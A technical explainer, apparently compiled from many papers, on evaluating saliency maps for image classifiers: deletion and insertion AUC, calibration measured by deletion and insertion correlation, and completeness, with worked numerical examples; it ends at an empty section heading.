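# Calibration of Saliency Maps and Faithfulness Metrics: Deletion AUC, Insertion AUC and Sparsity

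## Saliency maps, class scores and masking

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is an array of numbers, one for each region of an input, meant to show how much that region matters to a machine-learning model's output. Researchers use saliency maps mostly with image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into classes. They usually display the numbers as a heat map over the picture, with red where the numbers are high. Saliency maps are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of such networks understandable to people. For example, a doctor could use one to check whether a network that reports a tumour responded to the tissue or to something else in the scan.

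Dozens of methods produce saliency maps, and they often disagree about the same image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The maps therefore need checking. Two popular metrics, deletion AUC and insertion AUC, test whether a map ranks the regions correctly. But a map also gives each region a magnitude, and a reader who sees 0.8 on one region and 0.4 on another will probably assume the first matters twice as much. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, proposed what they believed were the first metrics to test whether that assumption holds, a property they called calibration.

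### What an image classifier outputs

For each class it can recognise, a classifier computes a raw number, the logit, which can take any value. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With z for a logit and p for a probability, the formula for class c is

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)).

The class score is the model's output for the class that the map should explain. Authors use the term for either the logit or the probability. For example, softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "sheep", "cow" and "dog" into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

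Logits and probabilities can behave differently. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) note in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. For example, logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0, namely 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A region that raises every logit by the same large amount therefore has a large influence on the "sheep" logit and none on the "sheep" probability. The probability of "sheep" can also rise merely because the "cow" logit fell, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits when they generated images to represent a class.

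Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives one example of a map failing when computed from a logit and one when computed from a probability. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map computed from the "tiger cat" logit also highlighted the dog. In a picture of an axolotl, the network gave the correct class a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, so close to 1 that small changes to the input no longer changed it, and the map computed from the probability missed the animal. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities, except for methods prone to this second problem. Cai says the choice is still debated, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticises attribution methods for generally failing to distinguish logits from probabilities.

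### Why real images have no correct map

A saliency map should describe what the model depends on, which may be something other than the object, so an outline of the object drawn by a person is an unreliable standard for judging the map. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a good map highlights the road, but a comparison with a box around the car penalises the map for this. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give a medical example in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to look for the cross, so a map that highlights the cross describes the network correctly, but a person would judge it a bad map.

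Nobody knows in advance which shortcuts of this kind a trained network has picked up. (Anyone who did would have little need of the map.)

One way around the problem is to build the data so that the correct map is known. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles onto backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. They drew the backgrounds from the same distribution for every class, so a background gave no information about the class. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy on the test images, and the team treated the shape's pixels as the correct map. That seems reasonable for identifying which pixels can matter, but it doesn't show how much each one matters, since a network might tell a triangle from a square by a single corner.

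In one experiment, *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with an "ideal" model whose score is the visible share of a known region, so each pixel's exact contribution can be calculated from the formula. This makes the test less realistic, as the paper acknowledges. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs reference explanations for binary images, time series and tables, and compares the maps with them.

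### Masking, and the effect of a region

With real photographs and real networks, researchers fall back on altering the image and recording how the class score changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) was an early example, covering portions of an image to find which parts mattered for the classification.

Masking a region means replacing it with content that should carry no information. This replacement, called the baseline, can be black, a constant grey, the average of the dataset, or a blurred copy of the same image. The effect of a region is the change in the class score when that region is masked or revealed under a stated procedure. If a classifier gives "sheep" a score of 0.90 for the whole photograph and 0.60 with the head blacked out, the head has an effect of 0.30.

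The words "under a stated procedure" matter because the results depend on how the image is masked. In a photograph taken at night, a black patch changes almost nothing, while a white one changes a lot. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists other choices that affect the results, among them the size of the regions and whether the score is for the predicted class or the true class.

The drop in class probability from masking a region also depends on what is already masked. Suppose a classifier has two classes, the logit of the second class is fixed at 0, and two regions each add 2 to the logit of "sheep". The whole image has a "sheep" logit of 4 and a probability of 0.98. Masking one region lowers the probability to 0.88, a loss of 0.10. Masking the other as well lowers it to 0.50, a further loss of 0.38. Masking either region lowers the logit by 2 regardless of the order, but on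 the probability scale the region masked second appears to matter almost four times as much.

An effect measured by masking stands in for the correct map, which is missing, and it depends on the experimenter's choices. Saliency maps also depend on such choices, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Faithfulness means how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on, and authors measure it in different ways. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* uses a strict definition, in which an explanation should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

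### How the methods make their maps

Simonyan and colleagues started with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model, the size of the weight gives the importance of the pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear model approximates it close to any given image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes. Their saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel.

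Guided backpropagation is a variant that sets negative gradients to zero as it passes gradients back from the class score to the pixels. Its maps are crisp, but Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. Its values sum to the difference between the class scores of the actual image and the baseline.

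Grad-CAM and its relatives work on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern at particular places in the image. These methods add the feature maps together with weights, and differ in where the weights come from:

- Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class logit with respect to each feature map, averages it over the grid and uses the average as the weight. It then sets negative values in the sum to zero. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result was a grid of 14 by 14.
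- *Grad-CAM++* (2017) builds each weight from a weighted combination of the positive derivatives only, partly so that the map covers several copies of the same object.
- Score-CAM, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, uses no gradients. It masks the parts of the image where a feature map is inactive, runs the network again, and derives the weight from the class score that results.
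- Ablation-CAM, by Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, switches off one feature map at a time inside the network and bases the weight on the drop in the class score.

RISE, LIME and SHAP do not need access to the inside of the model. RISE repeatedly dims random parts of the image to black and gives each pixel the average class score across the masks that kept it. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The weights of that model form the map. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the score when a region is added, taken over every order in which the regions could be added. The number of model runs needed to calculate this value exactly doubles with each additional region, so in practice SHAP approximates it. Masking methods generally require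 many model runs. *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) gives figures of 8,000 runs per image for RISE and 15,000 for LIME, while Grad-CAM needs a single run forward and part of one backward.

Some classifiers have built-in attention, meaning they compute a map while classifying and use it to weight parts of the image. B-CNN multiplies its feature maps by attention maps from a small learned layer. ProtoPNet compares patches of the image with learned prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges such prototypes in a decision tree. BR-NPA groups similar patches together, with no trained parameters in the attention step. Each of these models produces several maps per image, so getting a single map requires choosing one or combining them.

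### Order, proportion and concentration

Gomez and colleagues took one Score-CAM map, multiplied all its values by a constant and passed them through a softmax. As they raised the constant, the bright area shrank towards a point. The ranking of the regions never changed, so the deletion and insertion AUC stayed the same, even though the first and last maps looked very different.

A saliency map has three separate properties to check. The first is order, or whether the map ranks regions correctly by their effect. The second is proportion, or whether a region with twice the effect has twice the value. The third is concentration, or whether a few regions have high values and the rest have low ones. Checking order and proportion requires comparing the map with the model. Concentration, which Gomez and colleagues measure as sparsity, depends only on the map, so a map can be highly concentrated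 on a region that the model ignores.

A small example makes it possible to keep the three apart. Take an image with four regions, A to D, and a class score of 1 that falls to 0 once all four are masked. The effects simply add up. Masking A always removes 0.50, whatever else is visible, and revealing A always restores it. (This is the idea of the ideal model in *ShapBPT*, with four regions in place of pixels.) Four saliency maps compete to explain the score:

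| Region | Effect | Proportional map | Flattened map | Peaked map | Shifted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 1.2 |

All four maps correctly rank the regions in the order A, B, C, D. Each value in the proportional map is twice the region's effect. The flattened map makes D look nearly as important as A, and the peaked map makes every region except A look negligible. The shifted map adds 1 to each value in the proportional map. This keeps the gaps between regions the same but gives D more than half the value of A, although D has a fifth of A's effect.

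RISE can produce the shifted map. Suppose it masks these four regions at random and keeps each with a probability of one third. When A is visible, the average score is A's own 0.50 plus a third of the 0.50 that the other regions supply, or 0.667. The same calculation gives 0.500 for B, 0.433 for C and 0.400 for D. Multiplying these by three gives 2.0, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2, exactly the values in the shifted map. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) restates RISE's values as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included, and the offset arises because that mean contains whatever the rest of the image contributes. A fifth region with no effect would still get 0.333. Exact Shapley values for the same image would be 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, in the same ratios as the proportional map.

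## Deletion and insertion AUC: scoring the order of the regions

If a saliency map ranks the regions of an image correctly, masking the top regions first should lower the class score quickly, and revealing them first should raise it quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced RISE, defined two metrics to measure these effects. Deletion AUC (DAUC) is the area under the curve of the class score as regions are masked, and lower is better. Insertion AUC (IAUC) is the area under the curve as regions are revealed, and higher is better.

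### The algorithm

To compute DAUC for one image and one map:

1. Run the model on the whole image and record the class score.
2. Sort the regions by their saliency values, from highest to lowest.
3. Mask the first region on the list, run the model again and record the new score.
4. Carry on down the list, masking one more region each time, until nothing of the image is left.
5. Divide all the recorded scores by the largest of them.
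6. Plot the scores against the share of the image masked so far, and take the area under the curve.

For IAUC, start with every region masked and reveal the regions in the same order.

A "region" can be a batch of pixels or a cell of the saliency map's own grid. *Poly-CAM* (2022) used 224 batches of 224 pixels, which exactly cover a 224 by 224 image and require 225 runs of the model per curve. Gomez and colleagues mask one grid cell at a time.

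Authors differ on step 5. Petsiuk and colleagues leave it out and take the area under the raw probabilities, while Gomez and colleagues divide by the highest score on the curve. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which applies the curves to the input tokens of vision-language models, rescales each curve to run between exactly 0 and 1. It also replaces each deletion score with the lowest score so far, so the curve never rises. These choices change the area a good deal. If the scores along a deletion curve are 0.60, 0.30, 0.15, 0.06 and 0, the raw area is 0.20, and dividing by 0.60 first raises it to 0.34. Areas from two papers are comparable only if both papers computed them the same way.

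The usual baselines are black for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur for insertion because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. They chose a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. The term "black" is sometimes used loosely. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), for example, sets deleted pixels to zero after normalising the input's colour values, which makes them grey.

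### Earlier tests that removed pixels in order

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tried this idea before RISE, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They used it on handwritten digits to check layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score backwards through a network and divides it among the pixels. Black pixels had a value of 1 and white pixels −1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 flipped its colour.

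Bach and colleagues ran the test on 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The average score for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and very slowly when they started with those scoring closest to zero. Flipping high-scoring pixels in the blank background of a three turned it into an eight, which makes sense if the network relies partly on the gap at the left of the digit. They also recognized that photographs would be harder, since a grey box hides a flower but barely hides a grey road.

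In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the test to colour photographs. They replaced 9-by-9-pixel squares with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared mainly about the top of the ranking. Their score averages the drop in the class score over the steps, so it measures the area above the curve and a higher value is better. They compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, with a random order as the reference. On one dataset, the gradient maps did worse than the random order.

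Samek and colleagues define a heatmap as "an ordered set of locations in the image". This definition leaves no magnitudes to test, so evaluation was limited to order from the start.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, credit deletion to Samek and colleagues and insertion to Petsiuk and colleagues. They also point out that the two are closely related. Revealing the ten most salient regions leaves the same picture as masking all the others, so insertion is equivalent to masking the least salient regions first and reading the curve backwards. This holds only if both curves use the same baseline, but deletion usually uses black and insertion usually uses a blurred image.

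### The areas for the four example maps

The four example maps share the order A, B, C, D, so the model sees the same sequence of images for each of them. With effects of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, the class scores are:

| Regions masked (deletion) or revealed (insertion) | None | A | A, B | A, B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score during deletion | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Class score during insertion | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

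The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath. Each strip is 0.25 wide, so the first and last scores count half and the others count fully:

DAUC = 0.25 × (1.00/2 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0/2) = 0.3375

IAUC = 0.25 × (0/2 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.90 + 1.00/2) = 0.6625

All four maps therefore get a DAUC of 0.34 and an IAUC of 0.66. A map with the reverse order would get a DAUC of 0.66 and an IAUC of 0.34, and the average over all 24 possible orders is 0.50 for both.

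The sizes of the effects do influence the areas. Swapping A and B in the ranking raises the DAUC to 0.40, while swapping C and D raises it only to 0.35. In an additive example like this, swapping two neighbours changes the area by the difference between their effects divided by the number of regions. Ranking mistakes therefore worsen the score more where the effects differ more, regardless of the saliency values themselves.

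### Why the saliency values drop out

Suppose the saliency value s_i of every region i is replaced with g(s_i), where g is any strictly increasing function, meaning that g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b. The regions stay in the same order, so step 2 of the algorithm produces the same list. The list determines the masked image at every step, the images determine the class scores, and the scores determine the area. No other step uses the map, so neither area can change.

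Adding 1 to every value, as in the shifted map, is a strictly increasing function. So is squaring positive values, or replacing each value with its position in the ranking. (Functions that create ties are different. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and from then on the order among those regions depends on how the software breaks ties.)

The same proof covers the Score-CAM map that Gomez and colleagues sharpened with a softmax. That map came from ResNet50, a widely used image network, classifying a photograph from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species. Multiplying by a coefficient a and applying softmax replaces s_i with

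exp(a·s_i) / (exp(a·s_1) + exp(a·s_2) + … + exp(a·s_n)).

The divisor is the same for every region, so the function is strictly increasing for any positive a. The four versions in the figure change only the map, not the network, so they all depict the same decision. At most one can show the right proportions, and DAUC and IAUC don't indicate which.

When the proportional map is given the same treatment with a coefficient of 1, the values for A to D become 0.39, 0.24, 0.19 and 0.18, and A looks about twice as important as D. With a coefficient of 10, they become 0.992, 0.007, 0.001 and 0.0003, and A looks about 3,000 times as important as D. The true ratio is 5, but the DAUC is 0.34 in every case.

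The sort also makes it hard to train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion AUCs. A small change to a saliency value has no effect on the AUC unless it changes the order of the regions, and then the AUC jumps, so training has no gradient to follow. *Learn to Rank* (2026) avoids this by replacing the sort with a smooth approximation during training.

Magnitude can matter indirectly, through noise. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes an attribution method for language models that produces denser maps than its rivals. The method ranked second or third on deletion and did slightly worse on insertion, which the paper attributes to small noise that swaps the order of words. Noise can also reorder the regions in the flattened map. Raising B by 0.12 there puts it ahead of A and increases the DAUC to 0.40,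 whereas the same change in the proportional map leaves B far behind. A dense map can therefore score worse on the deletion and insertion AUCs, but only when noise changes the order.

### What the areas do establish

For a model whose region effects add up, deletion and insertion AUC are an exact test of the regions' order. A region with effect e in position k of the ranking contributes e × (k − ½)/n to the deletion AUC, where n is the number of regions. The total is smallest when the regions are sorted from largest effect to smallest, because the largest effects then get the smallest multipliers. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves this for linear models with the rearrangement inequality. Deletion AUC reaches its minimum if and only if the ranking follows the model's weights, and the same ranking is best for insertion.

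In real networks, regions interact, so the effect of masking one can depend on which others are already masked. Suppose a photograph shows two sheep and either one alone is enough for a class score of 1. The score falls only when both are masked, so the deletion scores are 1, 1 and 0 and the DAUC is 0.75. The insertion scores are 0, 1 and 1, so the IAUC is also 0.75. If both sheep are needed for a score of 1, both areas are 0.25. The order of the two regions makes no difference in either case, so a DAUC of 0.75 may be the best that any map could get. The areas are therefore more useful for comparing maps of the same image than as absolute scores.

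A low DAUC on a real network shows that masking regions in the saliency map's order, with the chosen baseline, lowers the score quickly. A high IAUC shows that the top-ranked regions are enough to restore most of the score. Unlike a person's judgement that a heat map looks sensible, both metrics measure how the model responds when the image changes, even if the changed images don't resemble its training data.

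This is probably the main reason why the two areas are still used despite criticism. They are also convenient, because computing them requires no human annotations, retraining or access to the model's internals. Ignoring magnitude helps too, because saliency methods produce numbers in different units (gradients, average probabilities, weights of a fitted model), and a ranking makes them comparable without conversion.

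Recent papers use the curves as a routine check and as a goal. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a network small enough for a phone to recognise the 38 hand signs of the Bangla alphabet. They used Grad-CAM maps to check that the network relied on the hand rather than the background, and they used deletion and insertion curves to check the maps.

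Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for the order that scores best. The basic greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the one that raises the class score most. With 64 regions, that takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the model. A greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination, so Gu and colleagues first look for a small set that works well together and continue from there. In one example, where a multimodal model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about an image, this raised the insertion AUC from 0.772 to 0.889. According to Gu and colleagues, search methods lead the field on insertion and deletion, but these methods usually return a ranking without magnitudes.

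### A high insertion score by a different route

A network might recognise a photograph by one set of internal features and its masked version by another. The masked image could still get the right class score, and the insertion curve would look the same as if the features had not changed. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. To see whether it happens, they built a method that only tries to raise the insertion curve, then examined the network's internals.

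Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), finds five masks for each image, which replace 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of it. It adjusts each mask pixel by pixel over 100 steps to maximize the class logit. Each mask must keep everything kept by the masks that replace more of the image. The saliency map is the average of the five masks. Zhang and McMillan scored the maps in the usual way on 3,000 photographs per network from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and ran further tests on the bird dataset.

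EQO had the highest insertion AUC in every setting of the main comparison. On ImageNet with ResNet50 it reached 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. But its maps consisted of scattered fragments, and three checks of the network's behaviour gave reasons for suspicion.

In the first check, Zhang and McMillan removed the features that the network had used on the original image. A layer near the end of the network has 512 feature maps, or channels, in VGG16, an older image network, and 2,048 in ResNet50. For each photograph, they switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had fallen by at least half. They then recomputed the insertion AUC with those channels off and divided it by the original value to get a ratio, ρ. A ρ of 0.4 means that 40% of the insertion score remains without the channels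 that supported the original prediction.

| ImageNet | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO, looser filter | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |
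| EQO, strict filter | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

EQO retained about 80% of its score, roughly twice the share for any other method. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 left every method's scores almost unchanged (ρ was about 0.995), so the difference comes from which channels were switched off rather than how many.

For the second check, they used EQO on an entirely black picture to produce a mask for each of the 999 classes that the network did not already predict. The baseline was not black, so the mask itself could create a pattern. ResNet50 predicted the target class in 97.1% of the trials and VGG16 in 94.7%.

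The third check compared the network's internal activations on the masked images with those on the original. EQO changed the activations most by mean squared error, with 3.62 on VGG16 against 1.17 for integrated gradients, the next highest in the main comparison. The result is less clear by cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the activations, because integrated gradients changed the direction more than EQO did. Integrated gradients had an insertion AUC of only 0.098 on VGG16, so unusual activations alone don't show that a method has found another way to get a high score.

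Zhang and McMillan then added a filter that blocks any mask adjustment that would push an activation further from its value on the original image. A looser version only stops inactive units from becoming active. Both versions, shown in the last two rows of the table, brought ρ back to the range of existing methods and cut the success rate on black pictures to about 0.1%, and both still beat every existing method on insertion. On VGG16, though, the insertion AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.566 with the looser filter and to 0.512 with the strict one, so much of EQO's lead apparently came from rerouting.

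EQO had the worst deletion AUC of all the methods on ImageNet, which was some warning. *Poly-CAM* proposes subtracting deletion AUC from insertion AUC to get a single score, but this would have hidden the warning, because EQO scores higher than Grad-CAM on ResNet50 (0.64 against 0.42).

The case against the insertion score is strongest for convolutional networks such as these two. On DeiT-Small, a transformer, Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of switching off channels. The ratio for EQO (0.453) was slightly below those of two ordinary methods (0.467 and 0.462), although the black picture still fooled the network 99.5% of the time. Switching off channels can also put a network into unnatural states, and no value of ρ marks the point at which an explanation becomes wrong. The choice of baseline doesn't seem to be the cause, since EQO beat its strictly filtered version on 500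 images with both baselines they compared, by 0.19 with a constant one and by 0.26 with a blurred one. They did not test more realistic replacements, which might leave less room for rerouting.

Grad-CAM, RISE and the other existing methods show no comparable sign of rerouting in these tests, so the experiment is mostly a reason for caution about methods that optimise the curve. The comparison leaves out search methods like those of Gu and colleagues. These methods can only switch whole patches on or off (64 patches in the ImageNet tests), so they are much less able to create a pattern than a mask that adjusts every pixel.

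## Calibration, and its measurement by deletion and insertion correlation

The flattened and peaked maps rank all four regions correctly but get the proportions between them wrong. Gomez and colleagues used the word calibration for the property that these two maps lack. They call a map perfectly calibrated if, for any two regions i and j,

s_i / s_j = v_i / v_j,

where s is a region's saliency value and v is its effect on the class score. If masking a sheep's head lowers the score by 0.30 and masking its legs lowers it by 0.10, the head should have three times the saliency value of the legs.

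As written, the formula has two small gaps. It divides by zero when region j has no effect, and a map with every sign reversed still satisfies it, because the minus signs cancel. Defining calibration as s_i = a·v_i, with the same positive number a for every region in the map, fixes both problems. A region with no effect must then have a value of zero, and a region that lowers the class score must have a negative value. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its maps can't be perfectly calibrated for an image in which some region lowers the class score.

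Gomez and colleagues proposed calibration as a property that might help readers of saliency maps. They left testing this to user studies.

### A word borrowed from predicted probabilities

In machine learning, calibration normally refers to predicted probabilities. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if about 80% of the photographs to which it gives an 80% probability of "sheep" show sheep. Gomez and colleagues took the word from research on prediction scores and applied it to saliency maps.

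Calibration of saliency maps differs from calibration of predicted probabilities. A saliency map's calibration can be checked on one image, while checking probabilities takes many, because a single image either shows a sheep or doesn't. Predicted probabilities also have to equal the observed frequencies, which come from counting correct answers, whereas saliency values only have to be proportional to the effects, which are measured by masking and depend on the baseline.

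A classifier can be calibrated without its saliency maps being calibrated, and the reverse is also true. Suppose a classifier assigns 99% confidence to its labels for a set of photographs, but only 70% of those labels are right. Its probabilities are badly calibrated, but a saliency map of its decision can still be perfectly calibrated, because the map describes what affects the score, not whether the score is justified.

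Authors also differ on how calibration relates to faithfulness. In the paper that introduced calibration, Gomez and colleagues describe deletion and insertion AUC as tests of faithfulness and calibration as a further aspect that both metrics ignore. Soon afterwards, *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) listed the two calibration measures among the faithfulness metrics, and Gomez and Mouchère's tutorial later did the same.

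Some papers include magnitudes in their definition of faithfulness but don't test them. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, define faithfulness as the extent to which saliency values reflect the true contribution of each region, which sounds much like calibration. They measure it by masking the regions above or below a series of saliency percentiles and taking the area under the resulting curve. Percentiles depend only on the ranking, so squaring every positive value in a map would leave their result unchanged.

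### Four levels of agreement

The table lists four levels of agreement between a map and the effects, from weakest to strongest. The numbers a and b are constant across all regions of the map, and a is positive.

| Agreement | Condition | What a reader can conclude in the example | Example maps that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | s_i > s_j whenever v_i > v_j | A matters more than B | All four |
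| Linear | s_i = a·v_i + b | The gap between A and B is 2.5 times the gap between B and C | Proportional, shifted |
| Proportional | s_i = a·v_i | A matters twice as much as B | Proportional |
| Equal in score units | s_i = v_i | Masking A lowers the score by 0.50 | None |

A map that meets any of these conditions also meets the ones above it. The definition by Gomez and colleagues asks for proportional agreement.

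Proportional agreement is easy to lose by accident. Many authors rescale a map to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by the range. Gomez and colleagues do this in the embryo study before they use a map as a mask. This rescaling turns the proportional map's values of 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 1.0, 0.375, 0.125 and 0. A now looks 2.7 times as important as B, and D looks irrelevant although it supplies a tenth of the class score. The rescaled map is still linear in the effects but no longer proportional to them. A heat map whose colour scale starts at the map's lowest value has the same problem.

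Some calculations depend on proportional agreement without stating it. Kibria and Lafond compared two versions of an image network on bird photographs, one trained first to classify the birds and the other trained first to write captions. One of their measures is the background's share of the total saliency in the map. Suppose C and D are the background in the four-region example, so the background supplies 25% of the class score. The proportional map gives a background share of 25%, the flattened map 44%, the peaked map 5% and the shifted map 42%.

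Kibria and Lafond found a smaller background share in the network that had learned to write captions. The comparison may well hold, since they used the same two attribution methods on both networks and other measures supported the result. But the map must be proportional for a background share to equal the share of the model's reliance that is on the background.

### Completeness

Equality in score units is related to completeness, which some attribution methods satisfy by design. Sarpong and Commey define completeness as the requirement that the values in a map add up to the class score of the image minus that of the baseline. Integrated gradients satisfies it. DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a network without using gradients, is based on a similar rule called "sum to difference".

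In the four-region example, the values in the proportional map add up to 2.0, but the total change in the class score is 1, so the map is not complete. Dividing each value by 2 makes it complete and gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which equal the effects. A proportional map therefore needs only a scale factor to match the effects, and completeness determines that factor.

For other maps, completeness guarantees very little, because it constrains only the sum of the values. Dividing the flattened map by 3.4 gives 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21, which add up to 1. The values 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.50 also add up to 1, but they put the regions in the reverse order. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, but in Zhang and McMillan's tests on VGG16 it did far worse on insertion than Grad-CAM, which doesn't aim for completeness.

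When regions interact, completeness can conflict with equality. In the photograph where either of two sheep is enough for a class score of 1, masking one alone has no effect, but a complete map must still add up to 1. A similar conflict arises for the feature maps inside a network in XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that Gomez and Mouchère describe. One of its conditions is that the weight of each feature map equals the change in the class score when the network runs without it. Another is that the contributions of the feature maps add up to the whole score. The method minimises an objective with one term for each condition, so it satisfies both only as far as possible.

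The total also depends on the baseline. Suppose the class score is 0.90 for a photograph, 0.02 for a black image and 0.20 for a blurred copy of the photograph. A complete map must then add up to 0.88 with the black baseline and 0.70 with the blurred one.

Units are a further obstacle, because a gradient gives the change in the class score per unit of change in a pixel and must be multiplied by the pixel's change to give a change in score. Captum, an attribution library, accounts for this in its version of infidelity, a metric that compares the score change a map predicts with the actual change. For gradient and Grad-CAM maps, Captum uses the plain difference between the original and the altered input. For maps that already include multiplication by the input, it divides that difference by the distance from the input to the baseline. If a pixel has a value of 0.8, the baseline is 0 and the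 alteration lowers the pixel to 0.6, the result is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter of the pixel's contribution.

### Computing DC and IC

Gomez and colleagues measure calibration with deletion correlation (DC) and insertion correlation (IC). Both reuse the altered images and class scores from deletion and insertion AUC, so anyone who has computed the areas needs no further runs of the model. To compute DC:

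1. Mask the regions in saliency order, as for deletion AUC, and record the class score c_k after the k-th masking, with c_0 for the whole image.
2. Calculate the drop that each masking caused, v_k = c_(k−1) − c_k.
3. Calculate the linear correlation between the drops and the saliency values s_k of the regions masked at each step.

For IC, start with a blurred copy of the image, reveal the regions in the same order and use the rises, v_k = c_k − c_(k−1). With s̄ and v̄ for the two averages and Σ for a sum over all regions, the correlation is

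r = Σ(s_k − s̄)(v_k − v̄) / √(Σ(s_k − s̄)² × Σ(v_k − v̄)²).

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the drops in class score, plotted against the saliency values, form a rising straight line, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Dividing all the class scores by the largest one, as some authors do when computing the areas under the curves, does not change DC or IC.

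The flattened map makes a good worked example. Its average saliency value is 0.85 and the average drop is 0.25:

| Region | Saliency minus average | Drop minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0375 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.0050 |
| D | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |

The products add up to 0.065. The squares add up to 0.05 for the saliency values and 0.095 for the drops, so

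DC = 0.065 / √(0.05 × 0.095) = 0.94.

The same calculation gives 1.00 for the proportional map, 0.96 for the peaked map and 1.00 for the shifted map. IC has the same four values, because in this example revealing a region restores exactly what masking it removes.

### The printed indices

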